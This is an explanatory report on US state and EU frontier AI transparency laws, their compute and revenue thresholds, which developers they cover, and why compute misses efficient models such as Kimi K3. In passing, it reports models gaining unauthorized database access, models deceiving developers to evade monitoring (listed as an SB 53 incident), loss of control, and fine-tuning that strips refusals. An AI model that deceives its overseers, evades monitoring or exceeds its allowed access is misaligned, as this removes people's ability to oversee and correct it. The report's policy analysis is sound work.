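# Who frontier AI transparency laws leave out, and what that costs when capable models are widely held

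## What do frontier transparency laws ask for, and why are they said to help whatever the danger is?

Frontier AI transparency laws require the companies that build the most capable AI models to publish how they manage the models' dangers and to report serious incidents to a government. California's governor signed the first of the US laws in September 2025. New York and Illinois followed, and the European Union imposes similar duties through its AI Act. Such a law is a transparency mandate, meaning that the developer has to disclose information but doesn't need an official's approval before releasing a model.

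People with very different expectations of AI support frontier transparency laws. They mostly argue that nobody yet knows which danger will matter most, so governments should begin with a measure that helps against all of them. Judging that argument takes some knowledge of how developers make models and what the laws require them to disclose.

### From training run to download

A model of the kind these laws cover is, in practice, a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how an input such as a question becomes an output such as an answer. During training, a computer has the model guess what comes next in a stretch of text, compares the guess with the real continuation, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the guess better. It repeats this over trillions of words. Shorter rounds of further training, called post-training, then turn the text predictor into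 an assistant and can also teach it to refuse dangerous requests. Developers increasingly seek improvements through post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of an international expert review.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb for text models is that training takes six operations per weight for every token (a word or a piece of one). A model with 100 billion weights that trains on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP. The US state laws start to apply at 10^26 FLOP, roughly eleven times as much.

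People can produce a capable model without the expense of a full training run. Anyone who holds a model's weights can fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on a narrower set of material. The resulting derivative model can have new skills or lack the original's refusals. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model, which is usually stronger. The student gains some of the teacher's ability with far less compute than the teacher needed.

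Whether outsiders can fine-tune a model depends on how its developer releases it. Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are closed models. The company controls the weights and customers send their requests to it, so it can watch for abuse, cut off a user or withdraw the model. DeepSeek's R1 and Meta's Llama 3.3 are open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Such models "cannot be contained" after release, as the Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* puts it, because other people can alter them to get around their safeguards.

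### The four duties, and what an outsider learns from each

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, is the template for other US states. It covers developers based on their training compute and assigns the heavier duties based on their revenue. Much the same obligations appear elsewhere. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that all nine include a published safety framework, a risk assessment and risk mitigation.

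The framework is a company's standing plan for catastrophic risk. California requires it to cover ten topics, including how the developer decides that a model has reached a dangerous capability, what it does then, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it handles risk from models that only its own staff use. If the company materially changes the plan, it has 30 days to publish the new version with its reasons. Outsiders can see what the company has promised, and the state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million when a large developer breaks its own framework. But the law sets no minimum standard for the plan, so a company with a weak framework can comply by following it.

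The second duty is to publish a report at each release, and this is where outsiders learn most about a particular model. The basic report covers only the release date, languages, intended uses, restrictions on use, and a way to contact the developer. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. Voluntary reports had already given an idea of what such reports can reveal. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), an expert study requested by Governor Gavin Newsom, quotes this passage. Under SB 53 a company may redact its reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of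 material it cut and why, as far as those concerns allow.

Incident reporting works differently, because most of the information goes to the state and stays there. A developer has 15 days to tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if somebody's life is in imminent danger. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets the ordinary deadline at 72 hours. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary document that explains how companies can meet the AI Act, sets deadlines ranging from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for harm to a person's health or property. California exempts individual reports from public-records requests and will instead publish an anonymized, aggregated summary each year, starting in January 2027. Readers may learn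 from it that some type of incident is becoming common, but not whose model was involved.

Whistleblower protection is meant to expose problems that the other three duties miss. SB 53 forbids developers to punish employees who work on safety risks for warning the Attorney General, a federal authority or their own superiors about a specific and substantial danger. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. Outsiders usually learn nothing from this duty, but a company that misstates its test results risks being reported by the people who ran the tests. New York's legislators dropped the protection from their act, which CSIS calls a missed opportunity given how little such protections cost.

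### The argument from uncertainty

The best-known joint statement of the case is Time's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), by Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. The two had disagreed about SB 1047, a stricter California bill that would have put duties on data-center operators as well as developers and required a way to shut models down. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, and the article came out weeks later. Kokotajlo went on to help write *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario of very rapid progress towards superhuman AI, which he described to Lawfare as his team's best guess at the most likely course of events. Ball went to work for a White House that was rolling back AI regulation.

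Their proposal asked for more than California later enacted. They wanted companies to tell the public when a major new capability first appeared in the laboratory, and to publish the goals and principles they train models to follow. SB 53 has no equivalent of the requirement to publish goals and principles. Instead of public notice of new capabilities, it requires large developers to send the state confidential summaries of any assessment of the risks from internal use, by default every three months. The article and the law still share much the same reasoning, which has three premises.

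The case for transparency starts from disagreement about the danger. Bommasani and colleagues sort the risks into three categories, taken from an earlier international expert report. Malicious use is using a model to attack others, for instance with a cyberweapon or a pathogen. Malfunction is harm that no user intended, including loss of control, where a model acts outside any human's direction. Systemic risks, such as mass unemployment or dependence on a single supplier, come from wide adoption. Each category has a different threat model, meaning an account of who or what acts, by what steps and with which capability. Harm from scams and fake intimate images was already documented in 2025. The evidence on biological attack and loss of control was growing but incomplete, and experts interpreted it so differently that some expected harm on a societal scale within months and others not for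 decades.

That spread leaves policymakers with what the same international report called an "evidence dilemma". If they act early on thin evidence, their measures may prove useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, it may arrive together with the harm. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, starts from the same dilemma, although by then models had found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. It presents the law as a way to ease the dilemma by producing evidence. Scott Singer was also a lead writer of the California study, and several other contributors overlap, so the report is not an independent second opinion. Some of those contributors have moved to companies the law covers. Ball, an adviser to the Carnegie project, is now at OpenAI, and Mariano-Florentino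 Cuéllar, who co-led the California study, is at Anthropic.

The next premise is that better information helps under all of these accounts. If misuse is the main danger, health agencies and software maintainers can learn from capability tests what attackers may soon be able to do. If the main danger is loss of control, the useful facts concern how developers use their models internally. SB 53 makes it a reportable incident when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, even if nobody has been hurt. In Time, Ball and Kokotajlo raised a third worry, that only a few companies and the top of the US government might know about systems of world-changing power. Disclosure is directly relevant to that worry. They also took seriously the possibility that AI will matter about as much as word processing did, in which case published test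 results would help to show that strict rules are unnecessary.

Incident reporting has a particular claim to help whatever the danger is because, as Bommasani and colleagues point out, a regulator who collects reports of harmful events can discover a risk that nobody thought to list beforehand. SB 53, as enacted, is narrower. It defines catastrophic risk as a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, arising through weapons assistance, unsupervised crime or cyberattack, or escape from control. Slow harms and unforeseen ones mostly fall outside this definition. Bommasani and colleagues themselves advised starting narrow so that trivial reports would not swamp serious ones. Still, the duty as written helps against several dangers that legislators already had in mind, rather than against any danger at all. The EU's list is longer and includes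 violations of fundamental rights.

Ball and Kokotajlo also call transparency "lower-downside" than other regulation. Bommasani and colleagues argue that AI is an immature industry, where more openness need not yet come at the expense of secrecy, security or speed. Companies already produce most of the information for their own use, so publishing it should come at "minimal, if any, cost". Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* makes a developer's case for transparency as a practical first step that would give policymakers the evidence to decide whether further regulation is warranted. A disclosure law also leaves most later choices open, since a legislature can add stricter rules or repeal it. A small exception is California's SB 53, which bars cities and counties from making their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

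The claim that the burden is "minimal" is easier to accept for companies than for the state. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that mandatory incident reporting run by the US cybersecurity agency will cost billions of dollars over ten years, though they expect the benefits to exceed the cost. The lost time may matter more than the money. If the people who expect catastrophe soon are right, a few years of collecting reports could use up the period in which stronger measures would still have worked. The California study's history of the internet supports this concern, since the internet's designers put off security until the flaws were too embedded to remove.

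Together, these premises suggest that disclosure is a sound choice under uncertainty, even if it isn't the best policy under any single threat model. A government that knew biological misuse was the main danger would target it directly. Disclosure only has to do some good in each case while imposing little burden. Similarly, decision theory shows that free information never lowers the expected value of a choice for one person who reasons well, because that person can always ignore it. But governing AI involves more than one person, and a published capability report also reaches attackers and rival laboratories, which is part of the case for allowing redactions.

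Information also has to change what somebody does. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that transparency is only a means, and that critics use the term "transparency washing" when disclosure replaces real improvement. They propose a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies describe their own practices and independent people check them. SB 53 is weaker on independent checking. According to CSIS, legislators added mandatory outside evaluation to the bill in July 2025 but removed it before passage, so a large developer need only state the extent to which outsiders took part. Illinois kept the requirement for outside evaluation.

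### The unstated premise

The argument also assumes that those who disclose are the ones who hold the dangerous capability, though its supporters seldom say so. A capability report helps a health agency prepare only if the people likely to misuse AI would use the reported model or one no stronger. Summaries of internal risk help with loss of control only if the model that escapes belongs to a company that files them.

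The case for placing transparency duties on large developers fits a world in which a few developers hold the dangerous capability. Ball and Kokotajlo wrote in Time in 2024 that the most advanced research was increasingly happening inside the largest companies, and named OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Meta. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, likewise based their case for reporting on frontier developers' access to safety information. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argued explicitly that frontier statutes should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. For example, when Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April 2026, after reports that it could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, a single firm controlled who could use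 it. A disclosure duty on that firm reached the model and, through the firm, its users.

Multipolar development is the opposite condition, in which many independent developers and users have dangerous capabilities. Open-weight releases such as DeepSeek's R1 push in that direction. Thousands of people can hold the same weights, some will modify them, and the original developer cannot see or report on what they do. One condition can also quickly follow the other. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones, so a capability that one company holds now may be on many private computers within a year.

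The California study's list of noteworthy frontier models in March 2025 already included R1 and two other Chinese models alongside those of the American companies. The legislators also anticipated the problem, writing in the opening findings of SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future, and that additional legislation may be needed when they do.

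## Which developers and models do the laws cover today?

California, New York and Illinois apply their frontier laws to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, and reserve the heaviest duties for developers that also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The European Union sets its main compute threshold ten times lower, has no revenue test, and lets officials add smaller models to the strictest category individually. It is hard to tell which companies these rules cover because leading developers often don't publish how much compute they used.

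### Compute first, then revenue

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the enacted statute in a public database of AI laws, contains the definitions that the other two states later adopted. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model is trained on broad data, produces general-purpose output and can be adapted to many distinct tasks. A system that only predicts protein structures would probably fall outside the law, however much compute its training took.

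The total includes the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) or other material change the developer makes later. A company that uses 8 × 10^25 operations on the first run and 3 × 10^25 on post-training has therefore made a frontier model, because the total is 1.1 × 10^26.

Anyone who trains such a model is a frontier developer, and so is anyone who has started training one and intends to use that much compute. A company can therefore come under the law months before it releases anything. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates are parents, subsidiaries and sister companies under the same control, and the revenue can come from any line of business. A car company's AI laboratory could count as large without selling any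 AI, while an independent laboratory with an identical model might not. Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, a start-up whose revenue jumped from $100 million in 2026 to $2 billion in 2027 would not count as large until January 2028.

A developer that passes the compute threshold, whatever its revenue, must publish a basic release report, report incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. In California and Illinois, it also may not retaliate against safety staff. A developer that also passes the revenue threshold must have a framework, include risk summaries in each release report and make regular filings on internal use. An analysis of the bill for the California Legislature describes the same split, with frameworks for large developers only and "a less stringent transparency report" for those with revenue under $500 million.

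As amended, New York's RAISE Act uses California's compute and revenue tests nearly word for word. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act on December 19, 2025 and the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. An earlier text would instead have covered models above 10^26 operations that cost at least $100 million to train, according to CSIS. The amended act exempts academic AI research at accredited colleges in the state and applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. Large developers must also register with an office in the Department of Financial Services, and those that are privately held must name every owner with a stake of 5% or more.

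Illinois used the same thresholds. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) set them at 10^26 operations and $500 million when the Senate passed it, and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records a 110 to 0 House vote with no House amendments. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the signed act's thresholds "materially identical" to those in the other two laws.

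The Illinois act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but it doesn't require large developers to have a framework until 2028. For a year, their release reports must summarize risk assessments made under a framework that Illinois doesn't yet require. This matters little in practice because California already requires one.

### Duties without fines

SB 53's civil penalty applies only to large frontier developers. The Attorney General can seek the same $1 million for a missing document, an unreported incident or a prohibited false statement as for a developer's failure to follow its own framework. New York and Illinois limit their equivalent fines to the same group, and those fines can reach $3 million for repeat violations. A developer with a frontier model and $400 million in revenue must therefore legally report a critical safety incident, but would pay no fine under any of the three laws for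 failing to report it.

California's whistleblower rules are an exception, because they bind every frontier developer and employees can enforce them. If a small developer punishes a safety employee for a protected warning, the employee can sue, ask a judge to stop the retaliation, and recover legal fees. Once the employee shows that the warning contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. SB 53 also leaves other laws in place, so a prosecutor might try to use a more general statute against a developer that stays silent. New York dropped whistleblower protection and gives private individuals no right to sue, so it relies largely on the goodwill of developers in its lower tier.

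SB 53's lower-tier duties apply to any "frontier developer", a term with no revenue condition, although CSIS describes the law as covering only developers that pass both tests. Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025) assigns most, but not all, of the requirements to large developers, and dates most provisions to January 1, 2026. CSIS gives the starting date as January 2027, which is when California's agencies owe their first annual reports. The CSIS reading is a fair description of who has money at stake, because the revenue test determines whom the Attorney General can fine.

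California's legislature seems to have left these rules unchanged in its 2026 session, though it passed dozens of AI and privacy bills. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) highlights two of them, AB 1405 and SB 813, which create a state-recognized system of AI auditing. Its key takeaways don't list a change to SB 53, although a small amendment could have passed with little notice.

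By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. It must consider, among other things, whether outsiders could verify that a company qualifies. The department can only make recommendations, so changing a threshold would require a new law. An earlier draft would also have required the Attorney General to send legislators a proposal if smaller developers came to pose a substantial catastrophic risk, but legislators dropped that clause, according to CSIS.

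### The EU's lower threshold and its power to designate

The EU's AI Act applies to "general-purpose" models, which are broadly capable systems much like the states' foundation models. According to CSIS, the Act's basic duties, mainly technical documentation and a copyright policy, start at 10^23 operations. That threshold is indicative and comes from European Commission guidance, not the Act itself. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations counts as a "systemic risk" unless its provider persuades the Commission otherwise. The provider must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity.

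The training compute for the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 falls between the EU threshold and the US one, which is ten times higher. The model has 405 billion weights and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. At six operations per weight per token, training took 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which matches the figure from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI development. A new model trained with that much compute would be in the EU's strictest category, but would need 2.6 times as much before the state laws applied.

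The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. It considers factors such as the model's size, benchmark results and number of business users. None of the three states gave an official this power. If a small model turned out to be unusually dangerous, the Commission could impose the full EU duties by administrative decision, whereas California's legislature would have to pass a bill.

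The EU exempts developers of open models from some duties. If they publish the weights, the architecture and information on use under a free and open-source license, they don't have to write the technical documentation, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption ends once a model counts as a systemic risk. An openly licensed model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations would normally have the lighter duties, while one trained with 2 × 10^25 would have the full set, like a closed model.

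The state laws have no open-source exemption. Under SB 53, letting a third party copy or modify a model counts as deploying it, so a developer that puts a frontier model's weights online must publish the same release report as one that sells access. The EU has its own rule for cases where someone else later modifies those weights.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
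|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lower tier** | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | About 10^23 operations |
| **Upper tier** | Also more than $500 million revenue | Also more than $500 million revenue | Also more than $500 million revenue | More than 10^25 operations, or designation |
| **Lower-tier duties** | Release and incident reports, whistleblower protection | Release and incident reports | Release and incident reports, whistleblower protection | Technical documentation, copyright policy, training-data summary |
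| **Added upper-tier duties** | Framework, risk summaries | Framework, risk summaries, registration | Framework, risk summaries, registration, yearly outside audit | Model evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity |
| **Largest fine** | $1 million per violation, upper tier only | $1 million, then $3 million, upper tier only | $1 million, then $3 million, upper tier only | 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, both tiers |
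| **Exemption by developer or license** | None | Academic research at New York colleges | None | Open-source models skip technical documentation, unless a systemic risk |
| **In effect** | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |

### Counting the covered developers

Published counts of the models and companies covered by the US laws vary widely. A Brookings analysis found that no model qualified, while other commentators name five to eight companies. CSIS, using Epoch AI's data, counted three models above 10^26 operations in May 2026: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. It found around fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26, which would fall in the EU's strictest tier but outside the state laws.

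At least one model is over the threshold. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 took 4.6 × 10^26 operations to train, and grades the estimate as high-precision because it drew on the training time, the available hardware, and statements by xAI and its founder Elon Musk. Even if the estimate were four times too high, Grok 3 would still be over the threshold. For Grok 4, which had the largest known training run, Epoch AI estimates about 5 × 10^26.

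Compute figures for most other leading closed models are much rougher. When a developer publishes too little for a direct calculation, Epoch AI estimates compute from the model's benchmark scores, using a curve fitted to models whose compute is known. When Epoch tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, the estimate was 1.5 × 10^25 operations and the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, so the method would have wrongly put the model above the EU threshold. Epoch doesn't use the method for "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1, because their scores may relate to compute differently.

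For example, this uncertainty affects whether GPT-4.5 is counted. CSIS puts it above 10^26, but a list that Epoch AI compiled around mid-2025 puts it at 6.4 × 10^25. GPT-4.5 would still qualify if Epoch's estimate were 1.6 times too low, which is less than the method's average error. The list also puts Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which CSIS leaves out, at 1.5 × 10^26. Epoch calls that figure speculative and thinks the true value was probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26.

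The totals don't match either. Epoch's list has 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP, plus 22 more that it couldn't confidently rule out, while CSIS counted about 18 roughly a year later. The number of models already trained can't fall, so the lower count must come from revised estimates or a narrower rule about which models to include. The CSIS figures are best read as a minimum.

For the state laws, the number of companies matters more than the number of models, because one qualifying model, even one still in training, makes a company a frontier developer. Epoch AI reports that the compute behind leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that pace continued after Grok 4 came out in July 2025, the largest training runs would have reached about 2.5 × 10^27 operations by mid-2026. *Model Size Scaling in 2023-2031*, a speculative post on the forum LessWrong, estimates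 1.3 × 10^27 for a model it identifies as probably Anthropic's Mythos 5. Even if that guess is ten times too high, the model would still qualify.

On this evidence, the state laws cover xAI and almost certainly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta is less clear. Its largest model on Epoch AI's list, Llama 4 Behemoth, was listed at 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP while still in training, but Epoch includes Meta among the five leading developers whose compute use it tracks. All five have well over $500 million in revenue, counting affiliates. A reasonable best estimate is therefore five developers in the upper tier, possibly a few more. The lower tier may be empty now, since the only models on Epoch's list with estimates above 10^26 FLOP come from xAI and Anthropic.

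Companies know how much compute they use but don't have to publish it, even in California's release report. It should become clearer which developers are covered once New York and Illinois publish the lists of registered large developers that both acts require. Those lists would still omit any company that wrongly decided it was exempt, as well as everyone in the lower tier.

### How fast the group could grow

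Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 45 and 148 models will exceed 10^26 operations by the end of 2028, with a median of 81, and that between 103 and 306 will exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25, with a median of 165 (both ranges are 90% intervals). They project the total compute available for AI, which grows about 4.1-fold a year in their median case, and assume that 40% of it goes into training released models, falling to 30% from 2027. They then divide the training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, when each tenfold step up in model size took roughly ten times as much of the total, and count the models above each threshold.

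Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reaches similar numbers with a different method, which starts from investment in the largest training run. Its median projection is about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. Its conservative and aggressive projections for 2030 are 61 and 528. Growth at a constant annual percentage rate between the two medians would give about 118 models at the start of 2029, above Kumar and Manning's median but within their range.

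Epoch AI projected that ten models would exceed 10^26 operations of training compute by 2026, but CSIS could find only three in May of that year. Secrecy probably explains more of the shortfall than slower training does. Eight of the 33 models on Epoch's earlier list, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had no compute figure.

Neither forecast directly gives the number of regulated companies. Kumar and Manning warn that their totals include models available only in places such as China, where EU and US rules would not apply, and leave out firms that might take on duties by modifying a model. Epoch AI counts a base model and its post-trained versions once, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 are a single entry, but a frontier developer must file a new release report for each substantially modified version it deploys. Most of the 81 models could also come from the same few companies, in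 which case they would add more reports than newly covered developers.

A fixed threshold also covers models that are further and further behind the leaders. With the threshold fixed at 10^26, each year adds more models than the last. Kumar and Manning also tried a moving threshold, which counts only models trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest training run to date, and the median projection stayed at 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. If the largest runs did reach 2.5 × 10^27 in mid-2026, a model that only just met the fixed threshold then had used 4% as much compute as the largest.

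## Does training compute pick out the dangerous models?

Training compute is a rough guide to what a model can do, and it becomes less reliable as developers learn to build more capable models with less compute. Lawmakers use it because nobody can measure danger directly, but developers know early on how many operations training will take. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, almost certainly falls below the threshold in the US state laws, yet it outperforms models above it.

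### Why lawmakers count operations

For years, training compute predicted a model's ability well. Around 2020, researchers found that a language model's errors in predicting text fall smoothly as training compute rises, and models with fewer errors were usually better at other tasks too. In *Beyond Training*, a study of how governments could regulate the running of models, Ansari (2026) grants that compute thresholds made sense in that period, when a few large laboratories produced the most capable models through a few very long training runs.

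A developer can also work out compute easily, in two ways. It can multiply the model's size by the amount of training data, or multiply the number of chips by their working speed and the length of the training run. The two results should roughly agree, so each is a check on the other.

A developer can do either calculation before training begins, because it has to choose the model's size, collect the data and reserve the chips in advance. Nobody knows for certain what the model can do until it exists. Duties tied to a compute threshold can therefore apply during training, as California's do. The EU's notification duty likewise applies once a provider knows its model will meet the threshold, as Quinn Emanuel's *EU AI Act obligations on general-purpose AI model providers* explains.

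Outsiders can partly check how much compute a developer used to train a model. Large training runs need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, and when a developer rents the chips, the cloud company has records of the rental. Ansari cites proposals for cloud companies to act as record-keepers and verifiers for regulators.

Using compute also means that officials don't have to define ability. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable*, the EU's AI Office used compute and the type of output to decide which models count as "general-purpose", rather than specifying the tasks that such a model must be able to perform. A model that passes the 10^23 threshold counts if it can generate language, or turn text into images or video.

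### Working out the compute for Kimi K3

The rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token is usually written C = 6ND, where C is the compute of pre-training (the long first stage of training), N is the number of weights the model uses for each token, and D is the number of training tokens. About two of the six operations, a multiplication and an addition, are used to predict the next token. About four more are used to work out how to adjust the weights.

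The compute estimate for K3 depends heavily on which weights N includes. The model has 2.8 trillion weights in total, but it is a "mixture of experts", meaning that most of them sit in separate blocks, called experts, and only a few blocks process any one token. K3 has 896 experts and uses 16 at a time, plus two that are always on. The model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, gives 104 billion active weights, and *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, a newsletter's summary of the company's paper, gives 104.2 billion. Using the total instead of the active weights would make the estimate 27 times larger.

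An outsider could easily have misjudged N, the number of active weights, before the weights came out. A commenter on *On Kimi K3*, a review on the forum LessWrong, guessed 65 billion from the published design. Another reader corrected this to 104 billion, and the commenter explained that the always-on experts had turned out to be very big. The guess was about 40% too low, so any compute estimate based on it would have been too low by the same proportion.

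With N = 1.04 × 10^11, each training token takes 6.24 × 10^11 operations. Pre-training therefore reaches 10^25 FLOP at about 16 trillion tokens and 10^26 at about 160 trillion.

Moonshot has not disclosed how many tokens or chips it used to train K3, or how many hours the chips ran, according to *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, a Chinese explainer from 华尔街见闻. The best available clue is the company's previous model, K2. Moonshot's technical report on it, *Kimi K2* (2025), gives 32 billion active weights and 15.5 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. If K3 was trained on the same number of tokens, its training compute would fall just under the EU's systemic-risk threshold.

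| Pre-training tokens | Pre-training compute | EU systemic-risk threshold (10^25) | US state threshold (10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15.5 trillion, as for K2 | 9.7 × 10^24 | Just below | Below |
| 30 trillion | 1.9 × 10^25 | Above | Below |
| 60 trillion | 3.7 × 10^25 | Above | Below |
| 160 trillion | 1.0 × 10^26 | Above | At the threshold |

The state laws count compute used for reinforcement learning and other later training as well as pre-training, and Moonshot seems to have done a lot of this later training. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, the company created 51.2 million sandboxes, small virtual computers where the model can practice tasks, across training and evaluation. It also trained nine specialist "teacher" models and distilled them into the final one. The summary gives no compute figure for any of this, and it isn't obvious how much of the teachers' training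 a regulator should count towards K3.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes an attempt, which takes about 2N operations per token, and then learns from it, which takes about 6N more. If each sandbox hosted one attempt of 10,000 tokens, this would add roughly 4 × 10^23 FLOP, enough to take K3 past 10^25 even if pre-training used no more tokens than K2's. The real attempts could have been much longer, since Moonshot trained the model for long tasks, but some of the sandboxes were only for evaluation.

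Reaching 10^26 in the same way would take an average of about two million tokens per sandbox, twice what K3 can hold in memory at once. The likely hardware also makes a run of that size unlikely. The explainer on 华尔街见闻 infers that Moonshot has several thousand chips equivalent to Nvidia's Hopper generation. If 5,000 of them each managed 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a typical rate in training, they would need about 58 days to reach 10^25 and 19 months to reach 10^26, but K3 came out only a year after K2. A larger cluster would take less time, so this estimate doesn't rule out a run above 10^26.

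K3 is therefore many times above the EU's 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models, and probably also above the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk. It almost certainly doesn't meet the 10^26 threshold in the California, New York and Illinois laws. Moonshot would have no obligations under those three laws for K3 even if it were based in San Francisco.

This is a problem for the state laws because K3 is a capable model. *On Kimi K3* quotes a preliminary, unofficial score on an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks. The score put K3 ahead of the models from Google, Meta and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. If K3 took between 1 and 4 × 10^25 operations to train, it beat xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 with between a fiftieth and a tenth of the compute, since each of those took roughly 5 × 10^26.

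### How less training compute can produce a stronger model

This is partly because developers keep finding ways to get more ability from each operation. Moonshot AI's release announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), reports an overall improvement in "scaling efficiency" of about 2.5 times over K2. If so, K3's methods need 4 × 10^25 operations to produce a model that would have taken 10^26 with the methods of a year earlier. The figure is the company's own and may not hold at every scale.

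Part of the improvement comes from a design change that lets each layer of the network draw directly on the results of much earlier layers. Moonshot credits it with about 25% higher training efficiency for less than 2% extra cost, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*. The company also made the mixture of experts sparser, so the model can store more without doing more work per token. The commenter on *On Kimi K3* estimated that having about 30 times as many total weights as active ones is worth a sixfold increase in compute. That number is a guess, but whatever the size of the benefit, a count of operations doesn't include it.

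Gains like these compound. If training efficiency rose 2.5-fold every year, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need 4 × 10^25 next year and 6.4 × 10^24 in three years, which is below the EU's systemic-risk threshold as well. Developers who are short of chips have the strongest reason to look for such gains. Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, said of the company's limited compute, "That forced us to focus on fundamental research and efficiency." Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) links her remark to US export controls.

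No single compute threshold can suit both a law meant to reach the leading developers and one meant to reach every model that could help someone cause a catastrophe. Because leading training runs keep growing, a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations covers models further and further behind the leaders, as noted earlier, and is becoming too low for the first kind of law. The same threshold is becoming too high for the second, because efficiency gains reduce the operations needed to train a dangerous model each year.

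Reinforcement learning weakens the link between compute and danger in a different way. The state laws count its compute towards the total. But reinforcement learning concentrates compute on particular skills, such as writing software or carrying out a long series of steps on a computer, while pre-training spreads it over everything in the training text. A developer can therefore greatly improve one of those skills while adding only a small percentage to the total. If the skill is finding flaws in software, the danger may rise much faster than the compute total.

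The laws do not count inference compute, which is the compute used to run a finished model. A "reasoning" model writes out long chains of intermediate steps before it answers, and it usually does better on hard problems when it can write more. K3 has three settings for this (low, high and max), and Moonshot's published scores all come from max. The weights are the same at every setting, so the compute counted under the laws is also the same.

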